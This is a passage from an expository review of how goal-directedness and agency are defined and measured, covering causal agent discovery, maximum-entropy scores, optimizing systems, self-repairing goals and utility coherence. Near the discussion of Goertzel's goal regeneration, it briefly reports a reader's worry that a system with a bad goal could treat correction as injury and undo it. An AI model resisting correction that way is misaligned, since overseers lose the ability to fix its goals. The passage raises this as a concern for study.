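The proof follows the same steps as the experiment with the mouse. When a decision affects a utility, the experimenter makes each variable between them copy the one before, so that the utility is 1 exactly when the decision is 1, and the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent chooses 0, which reveals the arrow. If the decision no longer affects anything, all policies are equally good, and the agent does not switch, by the third assumption.

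The theorem assumes a system that already consists of agents and shows that the procedure can restore the labels when they are hidden. It doesn't guarantee anything about real mice or firms, which don't always make the best choice. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions that respond to the experimenter's changes, but it may label other variables as decisions too. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy.

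Systems that keep changing are also hard to measure. The value of a mechanism is what the system settles into after learning, and measuring it exactly would take infinitely many trials. An agent that acquires a new tool every few days may never settle for long enough to be measured.

### Frozen policies and thermostats

Suppose someone rewires a heater to cool the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

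They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. After training, developers often freeze the policy. If its actions later have different effects, the frozen policy still behaves as it did before, whereas training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

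On the causal account, freezing a system's policy can thus end its agency without changing its immediate behavior. Someone who attributes goals by prediction has no reason to withdraw the attribution, because the goal predicts the frozen policy as well as it predicted the policy at the end of training. The two accounts differ on what to expect if the environment changes, and the causal account is the better guide in that case because it implies that the frozen policy may keep doing what used to work.

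But it isn't always clear what counts as frozen. Everitt and colleagues noted about Q-learning that a learner follows one policy throughout its life if the policy takes the whole history as input. If each trial is a separate run, the mouse's policy changes as it learns, and the mouse is an agent. If its whole life is one run, the policy never changes, and the mouse counts as an agent only together with the evolution that produced it. Similarly, when a language model with fixed weights reads in its prompt that the heater now cools, an observer can treat the prompt as an input to an unchanging policy or as part of what sets the policy.

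*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) models the learning itself by adding arrows from the outcomes of one round to the policy in the next. It then derives a timeless model of the system after learning has converged. In the main example, a program sees a variable that is 0 or 1 and must set another to 0 or 1. After each round, it shifts a probability by 0.05 towards its last response if that succeeded and away if it failed. The program learns either to copy what it sees or to do the opposite, depending on how the environment rewards it.

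In some special cases of this example, the variable that the program sees stops changing once the program has learned to respond to one of its values, so the program never learns to respond to the other. The program's policy determines which situations arise, and those situations determine which parts of its policy it learns, so the environment's mechanisms alone don't determine the final policy. Ånestrand's framework also keeps the possible values of every variable the same at all times, so it doesn't cover a mouse that gains an action halfway through learning.

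### Labels that depend on the other variables

Kenton and colleagues imagine three modellers describing the same process, in which a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. Each modeller includes a different set of variables.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
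| No blueprint | (absent) | Decision | Utility |
| No correctness | Decision | Utility | (absent) |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if the builders followed another convention or people measured temperature on another scale. In the second, changing the scale directly changes the thermometer, so the thermometer itself appears to be the choice. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the thermometer's mechanism is how it depends on the blueprint in the first model and which thermometers get built in the second.

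When a system gains a part and the observer adds a variable to describe it, a chance variable may be relabeled as a decision or a utility just because the model has grown. Before concluding that the goal has changed, the observer should also apply the larger model to the old system and compare the two sets of labels.

Sometimes a goal changes while its usual description stays the same. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the developers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the predictions and therefore the utility function. "Maximise predicted clicks" still describes the system, but the system may now prefer different content for the same person.

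Two agents with the same utility cause a different problem. In an *assistance game*, a human knows what they want, and a robot watches the human's choices and tries to help. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect one shared utility. The algorithm assigns all four decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think the algorithm draws the arrows correctly but groups the decisions wrongly, and suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might separate the human from the robot. For now, if a mouse built a helper to maximise the mouse's own chance of cheese, the algorithm would count the mouse and helper as one agent. If the helper wanted cheese for itself, the algorithm could find two.

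### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the earlier method doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. An observer can treat the cheese's location as a mechanism that the mouse's policy responds to, or as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before choosing. The causal structure is essentially the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the first version. Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, wrote that the definition works well when variables divide neatly into mechanisms and ordinary variables.

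Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), doesn't need the division. It returns to Dennett's idea that a goal should help to predict behaviour, and uses a causal model to work out what each action leads to. For every level of success that an agent could achieve, MEG considers the most random policy that achieves it. This covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. If there is a single decision, these policies have the form

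π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *s* is what the agent observes and the sum runs over all its actions *d*′. The number β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The score of an actual policy π with *n* possible actions is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(*D* | *S*) − ln(1/*n*)].

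This is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

In their example there is no ice. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy also assigns 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, so the score is

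0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Multiplying the utility function by any non-zero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The score for one decision ranges from 0, for random choice, to ln *n*, for a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value the agent's actions can't affect.

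MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about agents that can affect a distant outcome only through intermediate variables, which screen off their decisions from that outcome. If the observer allows any utility function over the variables being scored, such an agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the outcome. An agent that is goal-directed about next week is therefore at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so the observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. However, MEG can't show whether tomorrow matters to the agent only as a means. The terminal edges of Kenton and colleagues are meant to show this.

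"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The experiment enlarged the goal area from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When the algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy for a large goal area heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal. An observer could easily attribute that narrower goal to the agent, and would discover the mistake only if something blocked the nearest squares.

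In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise similar difficulties for MEG with more examples about mice. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go to the cheese if it could eat it only later. They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, so that random behaviour and the best behaviour look the same. MEG is zero in that case, provided that the utility depends only on ending up in the hole. The questions about the cheese are harder. If there is only ever one piece of cheese, "this piece" and "any piece" give each of the mouse's options the same expected utility, so MEG gives both goals the same score.

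Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Still, two observers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the situations to include will compute the same score. The situations matter because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different parts of the environment.

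### An action the mouse never uses

Acquiring a tool changes an agent's set of actions, and MEG depends on that set through *n*. MacDermott and colleagues do not work through such a case, and the calculations in this part are not theirs.

Suppose that the mouse acquires a straw that is too weak to move the cheese. "Push with the straw" becomes a third action, which never gets cheese and which the mouse never uses. The mouse goes on taking the cheese with probability 0.8 and moving away with probability 0.2. Moving away and pushing have the same utility, so every policy π_β gives them equal probabilities. The best fit is 0.8 for the cheese and 0.1 for each of the others. The score becomes

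0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.1 + ln 3 ≈ 0.46 nats,

more than twice the earlier score, although the mouse's behaviour is exactly the same.

The maximum score has also risen, from ln 2 to ln 3, so dividing by the maximum reduces the change but doesn't remove it. The result still rises from 0.28 to 0.42. With 97 more useless actions it would be 0.69, and it approaches 0.8 as their number grows.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. If the score is linear between those points, the useless straw raises it too, because it lowers a random mouse's success rate from 1/2 to 1/3.

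The last row of the table describes a strong straw that always gets the cheese but that the mouse still never uses.

| Third action, never used | MEG (nats) | MEG divided by its maximum | Performance relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Never gets cheese | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Always gets cheese | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

These changes make sense if the scores measure evidence against random choice. Taking the cheese eight times in ten is stronger evidence when two of the three options fail than when one of two does. The rise doesn't mean that the mouse wants cheese more, and it can happen without the mouse gaining a new ability. If the observer describes moving away as two separate actions, walking away and running away, and the mouse does each with probability 0.1, the score is again 0.46.

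One repair is to treat actions with the same effect on the target as one action. The useless straw then merges with moving away, the strong straw merges with moving towards the cheese, and the score is 0.19 in every case. But this works only when the effects are exactly equal. A strong straw that failed one time in a hundred would count as a separate action, and the score would drop from 0.19 to about 0.05. An observer could also merge actions whose effects are nearly equal, but would have to decide how large a difference to ignore.

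The labels of Kenton and colleagues are less sensitive. If the mouse gains an action it never uses, its policy still responds to the location of the cheese, so its choice is still labelled a decision and the cheese a utility. The labels don't show changes in how strongly the behaviour indicates the goal, but this is partly an advantage when a system is acquiring tools.

### Translating between levels

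Kenton and colleagues gave an example of a system that can be modelled as two agents or as one. An *actor-critic* program has a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. Their algorithm finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Neither has reward as its goal, but the program as a whole learns to get it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser model, with one agent that maximises reward, was also accurate.

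In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove the one-step case. They relate two mechanised models through three kinds of map. The first matches each high-level variable with a group of low-level variables, the second translates the values, and the third translates interventions on the mechanisms. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the low-level model and then translating the result always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the high-level model. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses category theory to state the corresponding requirement for causal models in general.

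Jørgensen and colleagues also attach the utility function to the agent instead of drawing it as a variable. Two agents can have different goals for the same variable, as when one wants more bicycles in the world and the other wants fewer. Anything would count as an agent under a constant utility function, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

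They prove a limit on where new agents can appear. A high-level variable is not a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of its low-level parts never respond to anything, as with frozen policies, the translation keeps every distinction among the variable's inputs, and every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. The result does not apply when the translation merges inputs. For example, a frozen policy may react differently at 21 and 25 degrees. If the high-level model records both only as "warm", the policy's average response to "warm" will change when the weather does, so the policy may seem to be adapting.

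A coarse model can also be approximately right. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. They treated each country as one agent and tried to predict its pollution after its citizens' preferences changed. When countries adopted the median vote, this method had an error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 for assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the method did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645.

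These maps connect two models of one system, but an observer could also use them to compare a system before and after it changes, though Jørgensen and colleagues do not propose this. For example, the mouse in the icy corridor can use its straw to drag the cheese over with probability 0.9, which no old action can match. The new model therefore doesn't translate into the old one, but both may translate into a coarser model in which the mouse either goes for the cheese or doesn't. If one utility function fits the mouse both with and without the straw, "the same goal" has a definite meaning in the coarser model. The straw has raised the success rate of going for the cheese from 0.70 to 0.9, which is a change in the mouse's circumstances.

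If the mouse sometimes walks and sometimes drags, the success rate depends on how often it does each, which the coarse model doesn't record. To fix the translation, the observer can restrict it to policies with one fixed mixture, which the definition allows, or add the missing distinction to the model. Jørgensen and colleagues place almost no general restrictions on how interventions translate, because they think any others should come from the particular case. This leaves the observer free even to choose a coarse model whose variables each have only one value, which fits every system and makes all goals the same.

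### Choosing the variables

Once the straw is in the model, the observer can test what the mouse uses it for. If the experimenter rigs the straw to push the cheese away and the mouse stops using the straw after learning this, the mouse was using it for its effect on the cheese. The experimenter can next make the supply of cheese independent of where the cheese lies. If the mouse no longer cares whether the straw works, it was moving the cheese only to get it. These experiments can establish that the same variable is the utility before and after the mouse gained the straw. They are quicker than collecting a long record of behaviour, and they can distinguish goals that have so far led to the same moves.

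Such experiments can't show that the observer has the right variables. An intervention sets a variable to one of its values, so someone must first list the variables and their values. The three modellers of the thermometer could run every experiment their models allow, get true results that never conflict, and still have three different sets of decisions and utilities.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that it is clear how to measure and set each one, its values cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another. This advice can show that a model is out of date. For example, "left" and "right" no longer cover every possibility when the mouse can drag the cheese. But the advice doesn't determine whether to add "drag" or a dozen separate movements of the jaw and neck, and MEG would give different scores for the two.

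*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes "agenthood" from "agency". Agenthood is the existence of a stable level of description at which actions are well-defined variables, and agency is the difference those actions make to the future. The distinction guards against some false positives. For example, an outside timetable can look like a series of choices if a modeller wrongly enters it as an action.

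Stability rules out some descriptions, but the blueprint and the thermometer are both stable and easy to intervene on, so the choice between them depends on the question the observer wants to answer. The designer's employer needs to know how the blueprint would change under a new temperature scale, while a shopkeeper needs to know only which thermometers would arrive.

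## Goals as states a system returns to

Causal tests change the effects of a system's actions and check whether its policy adapts. A simpler test is to disturb the system and see which states it reaches afterward. If it keeps returning to the same few states, an observer can call those states its goal without first deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins, or what the agent believes. This looks promising for systems that rewrite themselves, because a rewritten rule or a lost memory can be treated as another disturbance.

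### Basins and targets

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) considers a closed physical system that includes both what does the work and what is worked on. The system's *configuration space* is the set of arrangements it can be in. Such a system is an *optimizing system* if it tends to move from any point in a large *basin of attraction* into a much smaller *target set*, even when disturbed along the way. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint are an example. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't tend to return to its orbit after being nudged out of it.

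Flint's simplest example is a short program that estimates √2 by repeatedly reducing (*x*² − 2)². Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) from the current estimate *x*. If someone overwrites *x* while the program is running, the later steps correct it. The basin, meaning the set of starting values that lead to √2, is smaller than Flint's, which includes every number the computer can represent. Each step multiplies *x* by 1.008 − 0.004*x*², so any positive start below about 15.8 leads to √2. A start at −1 leads to −√2, a start at 0 never moves, and a start beyond about 22.4 in either direction makes the estimate grow without limit. Testing only starts between 1 and 10 would not reveal these exceptions, because all of those starts lead to √2.

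Flint uses *retargetability* to mean how easily a small change can give an optimizing system a new target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot can make it carry a vase to a different place, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

Suppose the robot changes its register from shelf A to shelf B. If the target set is "the vase is on shelf A", the system has left its basin, which in Flint's terms means it has died. The system is still in its basin if the target set is "the vase is on whichever shelf is recorded in the register". Both sets are tiny compared with all the places a vase could be, so both fit the definition, and whether the goal changed depends on which set the observer chooses.

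New tools are less of a problem here than for policies and teleo-environments. The target "the mouse has the cheese" isn't defined in terms of actions, so it still applies when the mouse starts dragging cheese with a straw. The configuration space does need to include straws from the start, but a space of all physical arrangements meets that requirement.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measures a goal's basin as the share of all states that lead to the goal. It treats a trained program as a fixed map from each state to the next, so every state leads to the goal, to another state where the program gets stuck, or to a loop. The share can differ from the success rate in trials, because a trial with a time limit counts slow successes as failures. It also depends on which states are counted. On a dry floor, a mouse that always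 goes right reaches the right-hand square from all three squares of its corridor. If somebody adds three squares behind a wall, the share falls from 1 to 1/2, although the mouse behaves exactly as before.

### Time, learning and degrees of success

In the discussion below Flint's essay, one reader objected that the definition requires an initial and a final state in the same space, separated by time. A program can minimise a function by solving an equation for the answer, without passing through any worse answers. Flint asked why depending on time should count against the definition, but agreed that one-step solvers were a fascinating case that deserved a longer treatment. The reader replied that neither the usual definition of an optimization problem nor the everyday idea involves time, so it would be surprising if time were necessary.

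The requirement for a single space matters more when the space changes. If a system gains a variable that the configuration space left out, its later states are not in that space, so the question of whether it has returned to its target has no answer.

A later review of the essay made a different objection, that its definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which world it is in, so it has to learn. Without this requirement, the definition puts agents in the same class as spreading bacteria and a warming climate. Flint had already treated goal-directed agents as a narrower class (a tree is an optimizing system but not an agent), though he gave no condition that distinguishes them. The causal definition of Kenton and colleagues offers one, that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A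 ball doesn't meet this condition, since it doesn't change its policy when somebody reshapes the valley.

The same reviewer pointed out that a target set only sorts states into good and bad, whereas a utility function can grade them. Suppose the mouse reliably collects nine pieces of cheese with its paws and twelve with a straw. If the target is "exactly nine pieces", using the straw would look like a change of goal. "At least nine" covers both cases but treats twelve as no better than nine, so we would have no reason to expect the mouse to use the straw.

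Some researchers exclude the ball in the valley by restricting which systems count as goal-directed. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Francis Heylighen defined goal-directedness in 2023 as convergence to an attractor, but only for systems far from equilibrium, because a ball settling in a bowl doesn't seem to want anything. The paper studies "creatures" in Lenia, a simulated world where some patterns maintain their own shape. Their goal, if they have one, would be to persist as recognisable patterns. The paper suggests placing balls and creatures on one scale by the complexity of their attractors and basins, but leaves open whether basin geometry is enough for a general measure.

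### Goals that grow back

A language model has no particular tendency to restore a goal that somebody deletes from its prompt. If somebody could delete the part of a person's brain that held the goal of being honest, the person's habits, memories and relationships might well bring the goal back. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses this contrast to separate three grades of having a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system. It is *stable* if the system doesn't drift away from it when deliberately modifying itself. The system *possesses* the goal if its ordinary processes regenerate a roughly equivalent one after the explicit statement is gone, and the regenerated goal again controls what the system does.

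The proposal extends an earlier one about stability alone. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, gave a system a second-order goal of making each change to its goals smaller than the last. If *G*(*t*) is the system's goal at time *t* and *d* is a distance between goals, the rule is

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)), for some fixed *c* < 1.

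Limiting each change in the goal to at most *c* times the size of the previous one still allows a large total change. If *c* = 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the later changes can add up to almost 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the goal may settle nearly ten units from where it began.

Goertzel argues informally that the rule makes the whole system a *contraction* on average, so any two starting states move closer together. All starting states would then lead to the same long-run distribution. The 2024 paper only sketches its proofs and lists ways the argument could fail, such as strong noise or a distance measure that ignores something important. But the rule doesn't imply a contraction, because two systems with different goals can each make smaller and smaller changes and still stay far apart. A true contraction would also be a strange way to keep a goal, since a system that began by wanting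 cheese would end up with the same spread of goals as one that began by avoiding it.

The 2026 version avoids this by measuring distance from one particular goal. Goertzel describes a dial that reads zero when the goal is fully in control and climbs as memories go missing or links to action break. A system possesses the goal if the dial meets two conditions:

- Repair: the system's normal operation keeps turning the dial back down.
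- Damage: harm raises the reading only in proportion to its size, so no small injury has a huge effect.

Mathematically, the dial is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls as a system approaches a resting state. Goertzel reports a theorem that a system possesses a goal if and only if it has such a dial, and that the system's expected recovery time can always serve as one. An experimenter could estimate this time by copying an agent into a sandbox, deleting the goal's statement or some supporting memories, and timing the recovery. A goal's *regenerative depth* is how much damage of each kind it can survive.

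Deliberate changes, accidental damage and repair happen together in a working agent. Goertzel's main result for this case compares how much repair reduces the agent's drift between changes with how much the next round of change and damage increases it. If the reduction is larger, total drift stays under a fixed limit, however many changes there are. If it is smaller, the goal can disappear after a finite number of steps that each look harmless.

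To illustrate the difference with numbers that are not Goertzel's, suppose each round adds 1 to the dial and an hour of repair then halves the reading. Starting from zero, the reading after each round is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. Suppose instead that repair removes at most 0.9 per round. The reading then rises by 0.1 each round, and if the goal loses control at a reading of 6, that happens after about fifty rounds. Goal drift in a language model would look like this second case. In the first case, more time for repair allows larger changes. With two hours between rounds, each round can add up to 1.5 and the reading still stays below 2. Goertzel likewise concludes that once repair is strong enough, no single change has to bring the system closer to its goal.

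Repair and a checkpoint that vets deliberate changes can't replace each other. The checkpoint does nothing about forgetting or tampering, and one approved change may be too big for repair to undo. In the agents that Goertzel works on, repair competes with other processes for computing resources, so an adversary could disable it by using up those resources, without touching the goal.

### Proofs, experiments and the map

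Goertzel's essay omits the equations and refers readers to a long technical paper for the theorems and proofs. The proofs apply to any system that meets their conditions, but whether a real agent meets them has to be tested, and Goertzel writes that the experiments are still to come. No one had measured a regenerative depth when the essay appeared. The belief that Goertzel's own OmegaClaw agents can possess goals therefore rests on their design, in which a goal spreads through long-term memory and guides later actions.

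In that design, each core value has its own region of the agent's knowledge graph. The region contains the value, the memories behind it and its links to decisions. Repair rules rebuild missing pieces, and the dial counts what is missing or disconnected. Since the rules may run in different orders, the designers also have to check that every order rebuilds the same value. Goertzel argues that if two orders rebuild different values from the same damage, the system never had one definite value.

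The repair rules work only while they can find the structure they repair. When a change replaces part of that structure, Goertzel requires a map from the old structure to the new one, like a script that moves a database to a new layout. For the mouse that switches from squares to smells, the map might turn "the square with the cheese" into "the strongest smell". The rules would then regrow the goal of following smells, and the dial would return to zero. It would also return to zero if the map had turned the old goal into "the weakest smell". The theory bounds drift relative to the map, so the map needs independent justification.

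A reader of Goertzel's essay worried that a system with a bad goal could treat correction as an injury and heal from it, because the dial measures movement away from the current goal but not whether that movement is damage or a well-founded revision. Goertzel had combined the two deliberately, because intended change is hard to distinguish from accidental drift, and doesn't hold that goals should never change. But the mechanism still needs a separate way to decide which changes to accept. Another reader noted that repairing one value may damage another. With several dials and limited resources, there may be no state in which all of them read zero.

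### What an update must leave alone

Goertzel's account doesn't cover changes to the repair target or the map. Other work examines whether anything must be exempt from change. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes four regimes of self-modification by how deep the change goes. In the fourth, a system revises the criterion it had been using to judge its own changes. Training a model on human feedback doesn't normally belong to this regime, because the designers or a fixed higher criterion control the revision.

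*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) asks what could make a system the same system after such a revision. Perrier represents the system's states as vectors in a space *V*, on which three operators act: *U* updates the system, *D* tells its features apart, and *R* represents the system to itself. Two operators *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. A *projector* Π is an operator that picks out one part of the space, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once (Π² = Π). If Π commutes with *U*, updates carry nothing into or out of that part, so it can serve as what persists. Perrier excludes the projectors 0 and 1, which pick out nothing and the whole space.

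Two states are enough to show how this can fail. Let *a* be "wants cheese" and *b* be "wants water". The update *U* swaps them, and *D* = diag(1, 2) labels them by multiplying *a* by 1 and *b* by 2. Let Π be the matrix with rows (*p*, *q*) and (*r*, *s*).

1. Π*D* has rows (*p*, 2*q*) and (*r*, 2*s*), while *D*Π has rows (*p*, *q*) and (2*r*, 2*s*). They are equal only if *q* = *r* = 0.
2. Swapping the two states exchanges *p* and *s*, so Π commutes with *U* only if *p* = *s*.
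3. Since Π² = Π, *p* is 0 or 1, and Π is either 0 or the identity.

No non-trivial projector commutes with both operators, so by Perrier's test nothing persists that the system can also recognise. The order of description and update also matters, since labelling *a* and then updating gives *b* with the label 1, while updating first gives *b* with the label 2. Perrier proves that this kind of mismatch generally carries over from *D* to any self-description built from it, unless terms cancel.

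The example also shows how much depends on the observer. The swap alone preserves the even mixture *a* + *b*, but *D* turns it into *a* + 2*b*. Two swaps bring every state back, so an observer who checked only after every second update would find a system that always wanted cheese. Many people would say that one system alternates between two wants, but Perrier's test can't express that, because the only projector covering both states is the excluded one.

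If the update leaves a third state *c* unchanged, the projector onto *c* commutes with both operators. Perrier calls this weak self-modification and illustrates it with designs such as the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The machine keeps the background to its proofs fixed. In strong self-modification, the update disturbs every feature that *D* picks out. Perrier concludes that identity then depends on which operators are treated as fixed in an outside frame.

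That conclusion doesn't always follow. For example, four states with labels 1 to 4 could be two food goals and two drink goals, with an update that swaps the goals within each pair. The update disturbs all four features, but the projector onto the two food goals commutes with *U* and *D*, and with *R* if *R* is the same as *D*, so "wants some kind of food" persists even though every specific goal changes.

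*V* stays the same throughout, and every operator maps it to itself, so a mouse can come to want smells only if *V* contained smell states from the start. The matrices *U* and *D* also stay fixed across updates. Perrier therefore shows how a system can lose track of itself inside an enlarged state space, but not what happens when it gains a kind of state that the space did not include.

### Rebuilding the variables

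Theoretical biologists have long argued that living systems gain such states. López-Díaz and Gershenson object to defining agency by return to an attractor, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all recover a stable pattern. These systems differ in where the standard for success comes from. Somebody sets a thermostat's temperature, whereas a cell has to keep certain conditions within limits to continue existing.

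López-Díaz and Gershenson build on Robert Rosen's idea of *closure to efficient causation*. An enzyme carries out a reaction in a cell but soon breaks down, so something has to make a replacement, and whatever does that needs replacing too. In a closed organization, the system itself makes all of these components. Howard Pattee added that an organism's symbols help to build the machinery that reads them, as genes do. Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr drew such organizations as diagrams of fabrication and assembly. These diagrams don't represent time, so López-Díaz and Gershenson add the different rates at which parts act, decay and get replaced. They cite Francisco Varela's argument that we can grasp the two sides of self-reference only by alternating between them.

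An open-ended system maintains its organization, but it also rebuilds its norms, the variables that define its viability, and its ways of measuring and acting on those variables. A ball in a valley can't do this, because nothing it does changes what counts as the bottom. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose experimental signatures for these abilities but call the signatures provisional, so this is more a research programme than a tested theory.

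The account allows more to change than the others do, but it still requires the loop of production to continue. If the loop breaks, there is no system left to have a goal. This makes "keep the organization going" a very durable goal, since any organism still alive has so far achieved it. But it hardly constrains more specific goals. A lineage of mice could stop eating cheese, come to depend on a new food and find it with a new sense without breaking the loop.

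López-Díaz and Gershenson also redescribe such an organization as a network of probabilities that change with its context, material and history. These probabilities must be defined over variables, so an observer who compares the organism before and after it is rebuilt has two lists of variables. The theory explains why the lists differ, but the observer still has to decide which variables on one list correspond to which on the other.

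## Coherent preferences when options and outcomes change

When an agent's possible outcomes change, some of the earlier ones often remain possible. An observer can then ask whether the agent still ranks those outcomes in the same order and by the same margins. Economists and philosophers have worked out how much this comparison can establish, starting from a theorem about agents whose possible outcomes never change.

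### What a utility function determines

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices among *lotteries*, which give each outcome on a fixed list with a known probability. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four conditions under which an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
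- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other such gamble is worse.

Suppose the mouse's outcomes are nothing, a crumb and cheese. An observer can assign utility 0 to nothing and 10 to cheese, then look for the gamble between cheese and nothing that the mouse likes exactly as much as a guaranteed crumb. If that gamble gives cheese with probability 0.4, the crumb has utility 4. The observer chose 0 and 10 arbitrarily, so any function *αu* + *β* with *α* > 0 represents the same preferences as *u*, and no other function does.

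This also determines what "the same utility function" can mean across two lists of outcomes. Let *u* be the mouse's utility function on the old list and *v* its utility function on the new one. If the mouse's preferences among lotteries over the shared outcomes haven't changed, *u* and *v* both represent those preferences, so there are constants *α* > 0 and *β* such that *v*(*x*) = *αu*(*x*) + *β* for every shared outcome *x*.

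| | Nothing | Crumb | Cheese | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before nuts | 0 | 4 | 10 | (absent) |
| After, mouse A | 20 | 28 | 40 | 100 |
| After, mouse B | 20 | 28 | 40 | −5 |
| After, mouse C | 20 | 32 | 40 | 100 |

Mice A and B both pass, with *α* = 2 and *β* = 20, although A would give up cheese for a nut and B would rather go hungry than eat one. The test therefore puts no constraint on the value of a new outcome. Mouse C fails because it now values a crumb as much as a 0.6 chance of cheese.

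The test also weakens quickly as the number of shared outcomes shrinks. With two shared outcomes, an observer can check only which one the agent prefers. Every utility function passes if there is only one shared outcome. For example, if a crumb had utility 4 before the change and −300 afterwards, *α* = 1 and *β* = −304 make the two agree. A mouse that has switched from squares to smells may have no shared outcomes until someone supplies a translation, as de Blanc tried to do.

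Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows outcomes to drop off the list as well as join it, and shows that no choice of scales will always make the utilities agree at every stage. For example, suppose a mouse thinks about three foods at a time:

1. In spring, bran, crumbs and cheese have utilities 0, 1 and 2.
2. In summer, crumbs, cheese and nuts have utilities 1, 2 and 3.
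3. In autumn, bran, crumbs and nuts have utilities 0, 1 and 5.

Any two seasons share two foods and rank them the same way, so every pair passes the test. The inconsistency appears only when all three seasons are compared. Spring and summer together imply that a crumb is as good as a gamble that gives a nut with probability one-third and bran otherwise, but in autumn a crumb is only as good as a gamble that gives the nut with probability one-fifth.

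New tools cause less trouble because they need not add any outcomes. The mouse's straw adds only a new lottery over the old outcomes. If dragging succeeds with probability 0.9 and walking right with probability 0.7, their expected utilities are 9 and 7, so the old utility function already ranks using the straw higher. But if "cheese by dragging" is a separate outcome, the old utility function doesn't determine its value, just as it doesn't determine the nut's.

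### Keeping the old odds

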